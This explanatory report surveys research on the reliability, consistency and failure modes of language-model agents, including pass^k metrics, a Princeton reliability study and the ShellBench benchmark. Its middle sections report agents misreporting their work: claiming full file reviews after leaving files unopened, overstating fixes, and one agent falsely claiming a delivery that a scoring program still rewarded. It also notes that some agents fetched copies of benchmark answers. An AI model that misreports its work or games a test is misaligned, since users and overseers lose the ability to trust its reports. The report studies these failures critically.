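*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimated beliefs from the model's internal activity instead of asking for them. It then measured how far each action departed from the one the model should prefer, given those beliefs. Reasoning reduced this gap on all three subsets of tasks, from 0.467 to 0.268, from 0.514 to 0.288 and from 0.316 to 0.199, while the estimated beliefs became less certain. These figures depend on how accurately the method reads beliefs from internal activity, a problem that Yamin and colleagues avoid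 by using only the model's outputs.

### Written reasoning and the answer given

Sometimes a model works out the right answer and then writes a different one. When Kelly and colleagues sorted the errors in their exam, 132 were failures on simple text procedures, such as reordering a string of letters. In 42 of these, the step-by-step working contained the correct result but the final answer was different. The smallest, fastest models accounted for 111 of the 132 failures. The counts are approximate because a language model assigned the causes, but this looks mainly like a fault of small models. It could still affect an agent whose developer uses a small model to save money.

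That count comes from a study of something else, and there seems to be no experiment designed to measure how often agents make this kind of slip. Researchers have paid more attention to whether the written reasoning reveals what actually produced the answer. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) treats a plausible explanation that hides the real reason for an answer as a separate kind of inconsistency. It is harder to detect because the explanation and the answer can agree perfectly. Kambhampati found that a model can do just as well with irrelevant reasoning text, so such agreement should not be taken as proof of how the model reached its answer.

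### Plan and deed

Figures on how often agents depart from their own plans in ordinary work are hard to find. The SPADE-Bench benchmark compares an agent's declared plan with the tool calls it then makes, but *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes it as putting the agent under deliberate pressure and using simulated tools. A rate measured under those conditions wouldn't apply to ordinary work such as reconciling receipts.

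Counting how often an agent departs from its plan would also be misleading, because some departures are justified. The receipts agent was right to abandon its first definition of a duplicate when the invoice numbers differed. It would have contradicted itself if it had changed the definition and then reported that it had followed the original plan, or if it had kept the plan and skipped a step without saying so. A useful experiment would have to record why the agent departed from its plan and whether it disclosed the departure.

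### The work done and the final report

The best evidence of contradiction in agents concerns their reports. Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models five jobs that each involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of several mathematical proofs. Nothing was broken or missing, the files fitted within each model's context, and the instructions put no pressure on the agents to hide anything. The researchers also planted defects in the files, and they counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's context, so an agent could get credit for a file it had barely read.

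Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading.

| Outcome | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened without mentioning it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened but claimed a full review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

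Agents that reported an incomplete review missed the most defects, but their users knew that the rest still needed checking. Agents that claimed a full review without opening every file missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file, and their users had no reason to check again.

Every model gave a misleading report in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. More capable models were no more honest about gaps. In a second experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required the agents to use subagents. The agents opened more files, but when they still missed some, they failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of their reports.

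These jobs were deliberately long and tedious because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates shouldn't be applied to short tasks. Companies have also released newer models since. But the false claims are hard to explain away, because the evidence against them was in the agent's own context.

Everyday reports have the same problem, though less often. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. Some of these claims may have been true, because the count includes claims that went beyond the evidence, such as saying that a fix works everywhere after testing it in one place. Of 339 claims that agents later admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69% overstated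 how far the task had succeeded.

In one session, a user reported that a program couldn't find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist", but it had no evidence that the code worked. The user restarted the program, got the same errors and complained. The agent looked again and found that its code threw away every database command because each one began with a comment.

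Some agents complete a task but fail to report it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that had to act in a simulated environment and then report that they had finished. InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 episodes but failed to report success in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report success in only four episodes.

Training may partly explain the false claims. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes a training task in which an agent had to deliver some audio clips. In two runs, the agent tried to deliver them before it had permission, and the tool blocked it. In one run the agent apologised, and in the other it wrote that it had delivered the clips. Both runs received full reward because the scoring program checked only the final state of the environment. Scoring like this gives a model no incentive to report a failed action truthfully, though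 one case can't show how common it is.

### Why a contradiction in a plan does more damage

Suppose the office manager asks the agent to recover the duplicate hotel payment of £312. In a chat, the agent might first say that the duplicate was the payment to Northgate Hotel, and later that it was the one to NG Hospitality. The manager would probably notice and ask which was right, and no money would have moved. But if the same contradiction were in a plan, the agent might ask the hotel to refund the first payment in step 2, then ask the bank to reverse the second in step 6. If both actions succeeded, the firm would have recovered both payments and would owe the hotel £312.

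Each step is reasonable on its own and no tool returns an error, so checking one step at a time would pass the whole plan. A checker would need the rule that exactly one of the two payments must remain, and someone would have to think to write that rule. The two steps may also be hours apart, and if the harness has summarised the context in between, the assumption behind step 2 may no longer be in the model's context when it chooses step 6.

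Other agents can spread the error. A false statement in a handoff file becomes the starting point for the next agent, which may have no reason to repeat the work. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's warning that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". If one subagent wrongly reports that it has read all its receipts, the lead agent may tell the manager that the month is complete.

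Yang and colleagues found that when a user caught a false or unsupported claim, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time. Their figures leave out the claims that nobody caught, which could do far more harm.

Chat answers can also do serious damage, for instance when someone acts on bad medical advice, but that person has a chance to notice the contradiction first. With an unsupervised agent, nobody has that chance unless the developer requires a person to approve actions that are hard to undo.

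### When a changed answer is a legitimate revision

An agent doing open-ended work needs to be able to change its mind. In deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added, but in everyday reasoning new information can be a good reason to withdraw a conclusion. Logicians call this default reasoning, in which a rule such as "birds fly" holds unless there is evidence of an exception. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) introduces the subject with the standard example. Someone who learns that Tweety is a bird can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, but should withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin.

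The receipts agent reasoned in the same way. It first said that two payments of £240 to Harlow Print were a duplicate, then said they were not when the invoice numbers turned out to differ. These statements contradict each other, but the agent had new evidence when it made the second.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 20 patterns of default reasoning. Several of the best models handled many of the patterns well, but most models either failed to separate default conclusions from strict deductions or treated a rule such as "birds fly" as if it had no exceptions. An agent that ignores exceptions might read "suppliers send one invoice a month" as a strict rule and flag a valid second invoice as a mistake. Asking for step-by-step reasoning often lowered accuracy. Among models that had scored above 75% without it, the average drop was 11 points.

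An agent can legitimately change its answer if it has a reason, such as a new result, a correction from the user, or an error it has found in its own work. A user who only asks "Are you sure?" has given it no new evidence, so it makes sense for the agent to check again, but not to reverse its answer just because the user seems doubtful. The database agent had a good reason to change its claim, since the user reported the same errors again and the agent then found the faulty code. But it should not have claimed success without running a test.

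The agent also has to withdraw the old answer and correct whatever depended on it. If it clears Harlow Print in its notes but leaves the £240 in the total of suspected duplicates, the total contradicts the notes. A short entry is enough to prevent this: "Harlow Print, £240: not a duplicate, invoices 1180 and 1207; removed from the total."

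## Does an agent that succeeds once succeed again?

The receipts agent could find and report the duplicate hotel payment, then miss it an hour later when the manager gave it the same files and request. Each report could be coherent on its own, so the only way to find this kind of inconsistency is to repeat the task. According to Rabanser and colleagues, tests of agents typically run each task only once and report the share of successes.

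### Two ways to score repeated attempts

Researchers who test an agent on the same task several times usually report pass@k, pass^k or both. Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent completes on at least one of k attempts, and pass^k is the share it completes on all k. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) traces pass@k to 2021 research on code-writing models. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* to test whether customer service agents could do the same job reliably. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half of the benchmark's tasks, and completed fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks on all eight attempts.

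Suppose an office gives two agents the same ten tasks every week, and both succeed on 60% of their attempts. The steady agent always completes the same six tasks and fails the other four. The erratic agent has a 60% chance of completing any task on each attempt.

| Score | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 60% | 60% |
| pass@3 | 60% | 1 − 0.4³ = 94% |
| pass^3 | 60% | 0.6³ = 22% |
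| pass@8 | 60% | 99.9% |
| pass^8 | 60% | 1.7% |

The steady agent is easier to plan around, like the scheduling agent that failed only on recurring meetings. The erratic agent's pass^k can be calculated with the basic formula for long tasks, using the number of attempts instead of the number of steps.

Real agents fall between the two, because some tasks are easy for them, some are impossible and some are uncertain. If pᵢ is the chance of completing task i, then pass^k is the average of pᵢᵏ over all tasks. For the steady agent, each pᵢ is either 1 or 0, so raising it to the power k doesn't change it.

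Testers have to estimate these chances from a few attempts. The usual estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. For example, if an agent succeeds on four of five attempts, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% success rate gives 64%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) works out how far such estimates vary by chance, and separates that uncertainty from the agent's own variation between attempts.

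Which score matters more depends on whether anything checks the results. If a program can check them, as a test suite can for some code, the erratic agent is the better choice, since three tries almost always produce a success. Without a check, nobody knows which of the three results to use. A high pass@k is also weak evidence of a high pass^k. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a reverse-engineering test on a single attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. If the 88.0% is an average over those four attempts, the model could have solved anywhere from 54% to 84% of the tasks on all four.

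### How the Princeton study measured reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, all at Princeton University, measured reliability separately from accuracy in a study published at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

GAIA has 466 questions that people usually get right but that require several steps, such as browsing the web, reading a spreadsheet and running some code. Rabanser and colleagues used 165 of them. The answer is normally a short fact, which a program compares with the correct one. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline or a shop, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent can look up and change records but has to follow a written policy. A program then compares the final database with the one a correct solution would produce. The study used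 26 of the airline tasks.

They ran every task five times under the same conditions. Then they changed the conditions:

- They reworded each request in five ways to imitate real users, for example "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is".
- They made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, through simulated timeouts, server errors and the like.
- They changed the format of the data without changing its content, so that 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM and some fields had new names.

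After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and had GPT-4o check the trajectory for broken rules. They used all this data to calculate twelve scores across the four dimensions in this table.

| Dimension | What the scores compare | Result across model generations |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, actions and costs over the five runs | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions and normal accuracy | Most models cope well with faults and new formats, but rewording still hurts some |
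| Predictability | Stated confidence and actual success | Confidence is closer to the true success rate, but often doesn't show which tasks will fail |
| Safety | Number and severity of broken rules | Clearly fewer violations, with wrong charges and refunds still the most common |

The score for consistent outcomes uses p, the share of runs in which the agent completed a task:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

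An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. Four successes give (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. The final score is the average over all tasks.

The steady agent would score 1. The erratic agent would score 0.04 over a very large number of runs, but would average about 0.23 over five, because a few runs often make an agent look more consistent than it is. Even an agent that succeeded or failed by coin toss would average 0.2 over five runs, so low scores indicate less consistency than they seem to.

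The formula in the first version of the study mistakenly gave a consistency score of zero to every task on which the five runs didn't all agree, even if four of them succeeded. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the researchers corrected it. In *New Paper*, their blog post about the first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave scores from 30% to 75%. The corrected scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which also includes newer models, range from 55% to 87%.

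### How much reliability improved in 24 months

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability rose only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench makes consistent behaviour easier because its airline agent has only a few possible actions, whereas an agent on the open web can take many routes.

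Agents mostly chose the same kinds of action on each run but varied the order. On Princeton's tracker, their consistency scores range from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for the order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less, perhaps because they can find more ways to solve a task. Models with reasoning were generally more reliable than those without it.

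The results on confidence are more worrying for anyone who wants to check only the tasks an agent was unsure about. One score is the chance that an agent was more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed. Guessing would give 0.5. The most accurate agent on the tracker completed 80.0% of its tasks but scored only 0.54 on this measure. Even if its average confidence roughly matched its success rate, its confidence would be almost no help in finding the 20% of tasks it failed.

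The apparent size of the overall gain in reliability depends partly on the scale. Between the lowest-ranked and highest-ranked agents on the tracker, accuracy rises from 16.7% to 74.6% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The share of failed tasks therefore falls by about 70%, and the gap to perfect reliability by nearly 60%. More accurate agents also tend to rank higher for reliability. The Princeton data support the claim that reliability has lagged behind accuracy, but not the stronger claim that it has stopped improving. The researchers concede in their blog post that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect that to happen, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

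Later evidence from diagnosing system failures is more encouraging. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had agents look for the root cause of each failure three times. Replacing OpenAI's Luna model with the stronger Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but the share solved on some attempts and missed on others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. This is only one comparison between two models, but it shows that a more capable model can sometimes improve on a weaker one mainly by being more consistent.

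### Why the same request can give different results

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software normally picks among the high-scoring tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same input should produce the same output. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but the results still changed from run to run.

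One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. If a computer kept only three significant figures, (1,000 + 4) + 4 would give 1,000, because rounding would remove each 4, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) would give 1,010. Real computers keep more figures, but a model does an enormous number of additions for each token. The company that runs the model also processes many customers' requests together, and the size of each batch can change the order of the additions. The effect on a token's score is tiny, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, it can change which one scores higher.

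One changed word in an agent's output can change the outcome of a task. A slightly different search query, for example, may return a different page, and the agent chooses its next step based on what it finds there. The environment can also change between runs, since agents on GAIA use the live web and the simulated customer in τ-bench may phrase a reply differently.

These changes can be almost invisible in an average. *MemCode* (2026) ran a long-term memory test six times with GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero, and the number of correct answers out of 1,540 varied by only 13. The totals for the first two runs differed by one. But the model did better on two types of question in the second run and worse on another, so at least some answers had changed from right to wrong.

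The Princeton study can't show how much variation remains at temperature zero for reasoning models, because users can't set their temperature. The researchers ran those models at their standard settings, which may include ordinary randomness. They also warn that developers sometimes need a higher temperature for the best accuracy, so agents in real use may be less consistent than the ones they tested.

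### ShellBench

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on work much like the receipts task. They grouped more than ten million requests that users had agreed to share, and developers built 100 tasks based on common ones. A typical task has a 43-word request and 188 files, which may include emails, receipts, calendars and spreadsheets. Some of the files are out of date or contradict each other, and a few are phishing emails.

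Code grades 10 of the tasks. For the other 90, a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checks the agent's work against a list of true-or-false criteria, usually seven or eight per task. The criteria cover correctness and safety, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them.

The first version, in November 2026, covered 12 models in five harnesses, with 53,100 attempts. A December revision added seven models and brought the total to 84,600 attempts. Each model tried each task three times in almost every harness, at each of three levels of reasoning effort.

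GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 62.5% of its attempts. It passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% on all three. This table compares it with some of the other models.

| Model | Passed on a single attempt | Passed on all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% |
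| Hy4 | 49.3% | 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 33.8% | 14.5% |
| Average of all 94 model-harness pairs | 42.9% | 26.5% |

A model with a lower success rate can be more repeatable. Claude Opus 5.5 passed fewer single attempts than Tencent's Hy4 but passed all three attempts at a task more often, and the same was true of GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6.1 Sol. These gaps are small and, with only 100 tasks, could easily be due to chance.

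GPT-6 Astra passed 75% of tasks at least once in three attempts, and 49% on all three. If it had the same 62.5% chance on every task, those figures would be much further apart, at about 95% and 24%. The model therefore tended to get the same result each time it repeated a task, and about two-thirds of its failed attempts were on tasks it failed all three times.

These figures also imply that after GPT-6 Astra passes a task once, it has about an 86% chance of passing another attempt with the same harness and settings, compared with about 23% after a failure. For the average agent in ShellBench, the chances are about 74% after a pass and 19% after a failure. One success is therefore good evidence that an agent can do a task, but it isn't enough to justify letting the agent do it unsupervised.

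In other tests, too, the variation comes from particular tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 87 tasks five times with one of Anthropic's Sonnet models, and the typical task's score hardly changed between runs. But of the 24 tasks the agent passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, completed 15 of 32 coding scenarios in all five runs, failed one in all five, and varied on the other 16. Its average quality score barely changed from run to run, so the averages alone would make it look very stable.

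The unstable tasks also differ between models. DMAIC-Bench labels some tasks "go" and others "stop". GLM-5.3-Flash was steadier on the "go" tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 on the "stop" tasks. A company that switches models may therefore need to check different tasks than it did before.

### Omissions and safety failures

Many ShellBench attempts failed because the agent left something out. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for a group with different budgets, diets and journeys, and write a note that names the files it based the decision on. In the November version, agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152. In 331 attempts, the only fault was that the note didn't name all the required files.

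The harness seems to have mattered here. This mistake was the only one GPT-6.1 Sol made in eight of nine attempts in the Codex harness, but in only one of nine in OpenClaw.

Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reported that 51% of all failures in the November version involved omitted information, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected the information but left it out of its answer. The 51% partly reflects the choice of tasks, since 77 of the 100 include a request to name sources. But those requests were explicit, and someone who has to defend a payment or a booking may need to know which file it was based on.

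Agents failed at least one safety criterion in 17.1% of attempts. Among attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% still failed on safety, with rates ranging from 4.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 23.0% for GLM-5.3 Flash. In a task about a clinic appointment, for example, a private calendar entry helps the agent choose a time, but the agent fails on safety if it mentions the entry in its reply.

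Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) gives a lower overall figure, 15.7%, from the November version. The later increase comes from the added models, several of which are weak, and doesn't mean that agents got worse in a month.

These percentages don't measure actual harm. On the tasks chosen for public release, the criterion that agents failed most often required a plan to cover a child's pickup from school. Agents failed it in 646 of 846 attempts, but they could fail by not mentioning the pickup. Another criterion concerned duplicate or inflated freight payments, and agents failed it in 340 of 846 attempts. That mistake could cost money if nobody reviewed the recommendation.

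### Could the tests be at fault?

Some benchmarks have contained serious errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 airline tasks from τ-bench because an earlier review had found faults in the other 24, including wrong answer keys. In the Princeton setup for GAIA, an agent could reach a file containing the correct answers, and some agents went straight to websites that had copies of them. The researchers blocked these routes and fixed a fault that had made every task with an Excel file fail.

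Wrong answer keys don't explain the inconsistency, however. An agent that does the same thing five times gets the same mark five times, even if the mark is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set of airline tasks with the corrected one, accuracy rose for every agent and the agents' stated confidence matched their results much better, but consistency didn't reliably improve. The corrected set has only 26 tasks, so each makes up almost 4% of the score.

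A more serious objection is that ShellBench's grading is all-or-nothing. A note that recommends the right restaurant but omits a file gets the same mark as one that recommends a closed restaurant. For someone who only wanted a place to eat, the success rate on that task would be 98%, not 29%. Strict grading can also make an agent look more erratic, because missing one minor requirement on some attempts is enough to change the result of the whole task. The 48.8% is best read as the share of tasks on which GPT-6 Astra met every requirement three times in a row. It may have produced something useful much more often.

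*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) acknowledges that the judge could add variation of its own, because it graded each attempt only once. Small errors add up when every criterion has to pass. If the judge wrongly failed 1% of criteria at random, a perfect agent on a task with eight criteria would pass a single attempt 92% of the time and all three of three attempts only 79% of the time.

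People graded a sample of 278 criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on 89.9% of them. They confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, including 10 of 17 on safety, so some attempts probably deserved a better mark. The judge is also one of the models in the test. Koc and colleagues didn't have people grade whole attempts, so we can't tell how much of the difference between 62.5% and 48.8% comes from grading.

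Evidence from other benchmarks suggests that the judge isn't the main cause. *MLIRBench* (2026) had a model grade the same 900 answers again, and each tested model's average score moved by at most 1.15 points out of 100, though individual verdicts may have changed more. In AgentLens, 60.5% of the variation in the overall score came from whether the agent had reached a state that a program could verify. The τ-bench results in the Princeton study are stronger evidence, because a program decides whether the agent succeeded by comparing databases, without a judge.

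Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness per benchmark and acknowledge that another might have given different results. ShellBench shows that the choice of harness could matter a lot for a single model. GPT-6 Astra passed all three attempts on 54.7% of tasks in Codex but on 37.7% in Claude Code, and Meta's Muse Wonder Full ranged from 35.7% in a harness called Pi to 13.7% in Claude Code. But GPT-6 Astra was inconsistent in all five harnesses, with its rate of passing all three attempts at least ten percentage points below its success rate on a single attempt.

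### When variation is useful

Not every difference between runs is a fault. If the receipts agent starts with the hotel invoices on one run and the printer's invoices on the next, the manager has no reason to care as long as both reports are right. An auditor might care, because a fixed order is easier to review. Rabanser and colleagues count differences in the order of actions against an agent by default, but say users can leave this score out where flexibility is more valuable. An agent used for brainstorming, for example, is more useful if its ideas vary between runs.

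Variation also means that a failed task may succeed when repeated. The steady agent will fail its four hard tasks however often the office repeats them, but the erratic agent will probably complete them within a few attempts. Someone or something still has to recognise the successful attempt, so variation helps most with work that a program or a person can check easily. Once an agent has found a method that works, there is less reason to let it improvise. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan speculate that agents could explore different strategies during development and then follow one consistent plan in use.

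### Would enough accuracy make reliability redundant?

An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so the distinction between accuracy and consistency must eventually disappear. If a is the success rate on a single attempt, then even in the worst case

pass^k ≥ 1 − k(1 − a)

An agent with 99% accuracy completes at least 97% of its tasks on all three of three attempts, however inconsistent it is, because a 1% failure rate per attempt can affect at most 3% of tasks over three attempts. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy is 62.5%, low enough that it could fail every task at least once in three attempts, so accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that it completes any task all three times.

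The accuracy an agent needs depends on how often it repeats the work. Suppose an agent attempts each task 100 times. If it has 99% accuracy because it always succeeds at the same 99% of tasks, it would complete 99% of them every time, but if it has an independent 99% chance of success on each attempt, it would complete only 37% of them every time. Raising that chance to 99.9% would bring the figure to 90%. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that unsupervised agents in high-stakes work would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate concern. They don't believe that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level, though they present this as a forecast.

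Even an agent that handled 1,000 requests a day with 99.9% accuracy would fail about once a day, and its success rate would not show how much harm that failure did.

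## What goes wrong in realistic multi-step work?

A success rate doesn't show how an agent fails. Somebody will soon notice an agent that wastes time reopening an unreadable file, but an agent that misreads an amount and carries on may produce a report that looks complete despite the error. To tell such failures apart, researchers read the trajectories (the records of the agent's steps), or have a language model read them, and label what went wrong.

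### Eight kinds of failure

Researchers name and divide the failures differently, but most of them fit into eight kinds.

| Kind of failure | What it could look like in the receipts task |
|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete plan | The plan never opens February's payments, so the agent misses a duplicate |
| Lost requirement | The agent edits the spreadsheet, which the manager had forbidden |
| False picture of the current state | The agent believes it has read a receipt that never loaded |
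| Misused tool | The agent sends the scanning tool a page number that doesn't exist |
| Repeated loop | The agent opens the same blurred receipt again and again |
| Unnoticed error | The agent records £18 as £78 and carries on |
| Early stopping | The agent reports success before it has looked for duplicates |
| Conflict between agents | One subagent records totals with tax and another without |

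The kinds overlap. An agent that wrongly believes a file is missing may search for it in a loop and then give up early.

Agents can make mistakes by acting on assumptions they could have checked. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to count files. It saved the list to a text file, so the command printed nothing on the screen. The agent concluded that there were no files and answered zero. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), which examined 900 trajectories, found agents guessing the layout of a database they could have inspected. Some also replaced a missing item with a similar one instead of reporting that it was missing.

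Agents can recover from most mistakes if they notice them in time, but they often don't. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) used GPT-5.6 Terra to mark every wrong step that Qwen3-8B took on two tests of tool use. About 84% of the trajectories contained at least one error, and the agent later repaired only 19% of its wrong steps. Qwen3-8B is a small model, so leading models probably do much better. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also found that agents rarely recover. In long trajectories, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Self-conditioning may explain part of the fall, though the later steps may also have been harder.

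Researchers don't agree on which kind of failure is most common. In ShellBench, about half of failures involved omitted information. In a set of investigation tasks, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) attributed 15.7% of failures to repeated steps, 11.8% to ignored task instructions and 6.2% to early stopping. These figures depend heavily on the tasks and on how the researchers define each kind of failure.

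What goes wrong also depends on the model. Ruby on Rails (2026), a project that maintains software for building websites, published 792 coding runs by several agents. When Claude Fable 5 failed, it had usually worked in the wrong place. Only a quarter of its failed runs changed the files that needed fixing. The GPT-5.6 models found the right files in nearly 80% of their failed runs but fixed them incorrectly. Each model failed only a handful of times, so the project calls this difference a hint. If it holds up, reviewers should first check which files Fable changed, but concentrate on the changes themselves when reviewing GPT-5.6's work.

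### What happens as tasks get longer

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called HORIZON, published in April 2026, to study how failures change as tasks get longer. They lengthened short tasks either by adding steps that the agent couldn't skip, such as a permission check, or by joining several tasks into one. The tasks involve websites, operating-system commands, database queries and a simulated robot with two arms. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 made 3,132 attempts and failed 1,995 of them.

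| Domain | Attempts | Success rate | Failures labelled "planning error" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 767 | 24.1% | 74.9% |
| Operating system | 2,146 | 40.3% | 36.7% |
| Databases | 84 | 36.9% | 79.3% |
| Robot arms | 135 | 42.2% | 94.9% |

Success rates usually held up through the first small increases in task length, then dropped sharply. On the robot tasks, the drop came immediately. GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 92.6% at the shortest length to 40.7% at the next, and to 7.4% at the longest. Part of the drop on the website and operating-system tasks was inevitable, because the researchers started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had just solved, so its success rate on the shortest ones was bound to be high.

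A language model labelled the failures. To check its labels, two experts each labelled the same 40 failed trajectories. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and the model agreed with one of them at 0.84. The model therefore seems to apply the labels about as well as a person does, but 40 trajectories is a small sample for a scheme with seven categories.

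The table may overstate how often agents fail at planning, because its planning label also covers single wrong actions, such as a command with a syntax error, which are failures of execution. In the robot tasks, the model had to write out every movement in advance and got no feedback, so little else could go wrong. The operating-system tasks are more informative because the agent could see the result of each command. In those tasks, misunderstood instructions made up 25.9% of failures, trouble with the environment 17.3% and memory limits 15.1%.

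Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. This is plausible, but they break failures down only by domain and model, not by task length. Their counts also fit poorly with the claim that forgetting (ignoring an instruction that is still in the context) is a main bottleneck. Forgetting and false assumptions together made up only about 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude's.

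Memory limits caused 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2.2% of Claude's. Claude had more trouble with the environment, which accounted for 32.5% of its failures. One chart caption in the paper gives the same success rates but names two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it is not entirely certain which models these figures describe.

### Software work and document work

Agents do worse on longer tasks on average, but a longer task isn't always harder. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 396 tasks that would take a person anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours. Each model tried each task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed attempts. With the simpler harness, the models passed an average of 76.3% of attempts at the shortest tasks and 52.1% at the longest.

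The researchers also gave partial credit for finished subtasks. This table shows the average credit, again for the simpler harness.

| Domain | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 90% | 59% | 57% | 44% |
| Web research | 80% | 72% | 59% | 63% |
| Document processing | 74% | 69% | 66% | 71% |

Credit for software tasks fell by about half, while credit for document tasks hardly changed. This is probably because the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because a short program can merge hundreds of records at once. A software task of the same length needs 15 to 25 calls. The receipts task is closer to the document tasks, at least once the agent has read the scans.

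Khanal and colleagues also argue that success falls faster than the basic formula predicts. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts that it would pass 0.758⁴, or 33%, of tasks four times as long. It passed only 22.2%. But eight of the ten models did better than this calculation predicts. The factor of four is also too low, because the 30-to-120-minute tasks take people at least six times as long as the shortest ones. With a factor of six, all ten models did better than predicted. The study is therefore stronger evidence that success falls with task length than evidence that it falls unusually fast.

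Its most striking figure is a breakdown rate of up to 19%. The researchers call these breakdowns "meltdowns", meaning that an agent stops making coherent progress. They detect them from the mix of tools in the agent's last five calls. If pᵢ is the share of those calls that used tool i, the mix has an entropy of

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

H is zero if all five calls used the same tool, and rises as the calls spread over more tools. The study counts a breakdown when H is rising and exceeds 1.711. With three tools, H can't exceed log₂ 3, or about 1.585, so the agent has to use at least four different tools in five calls to cross the threshold.

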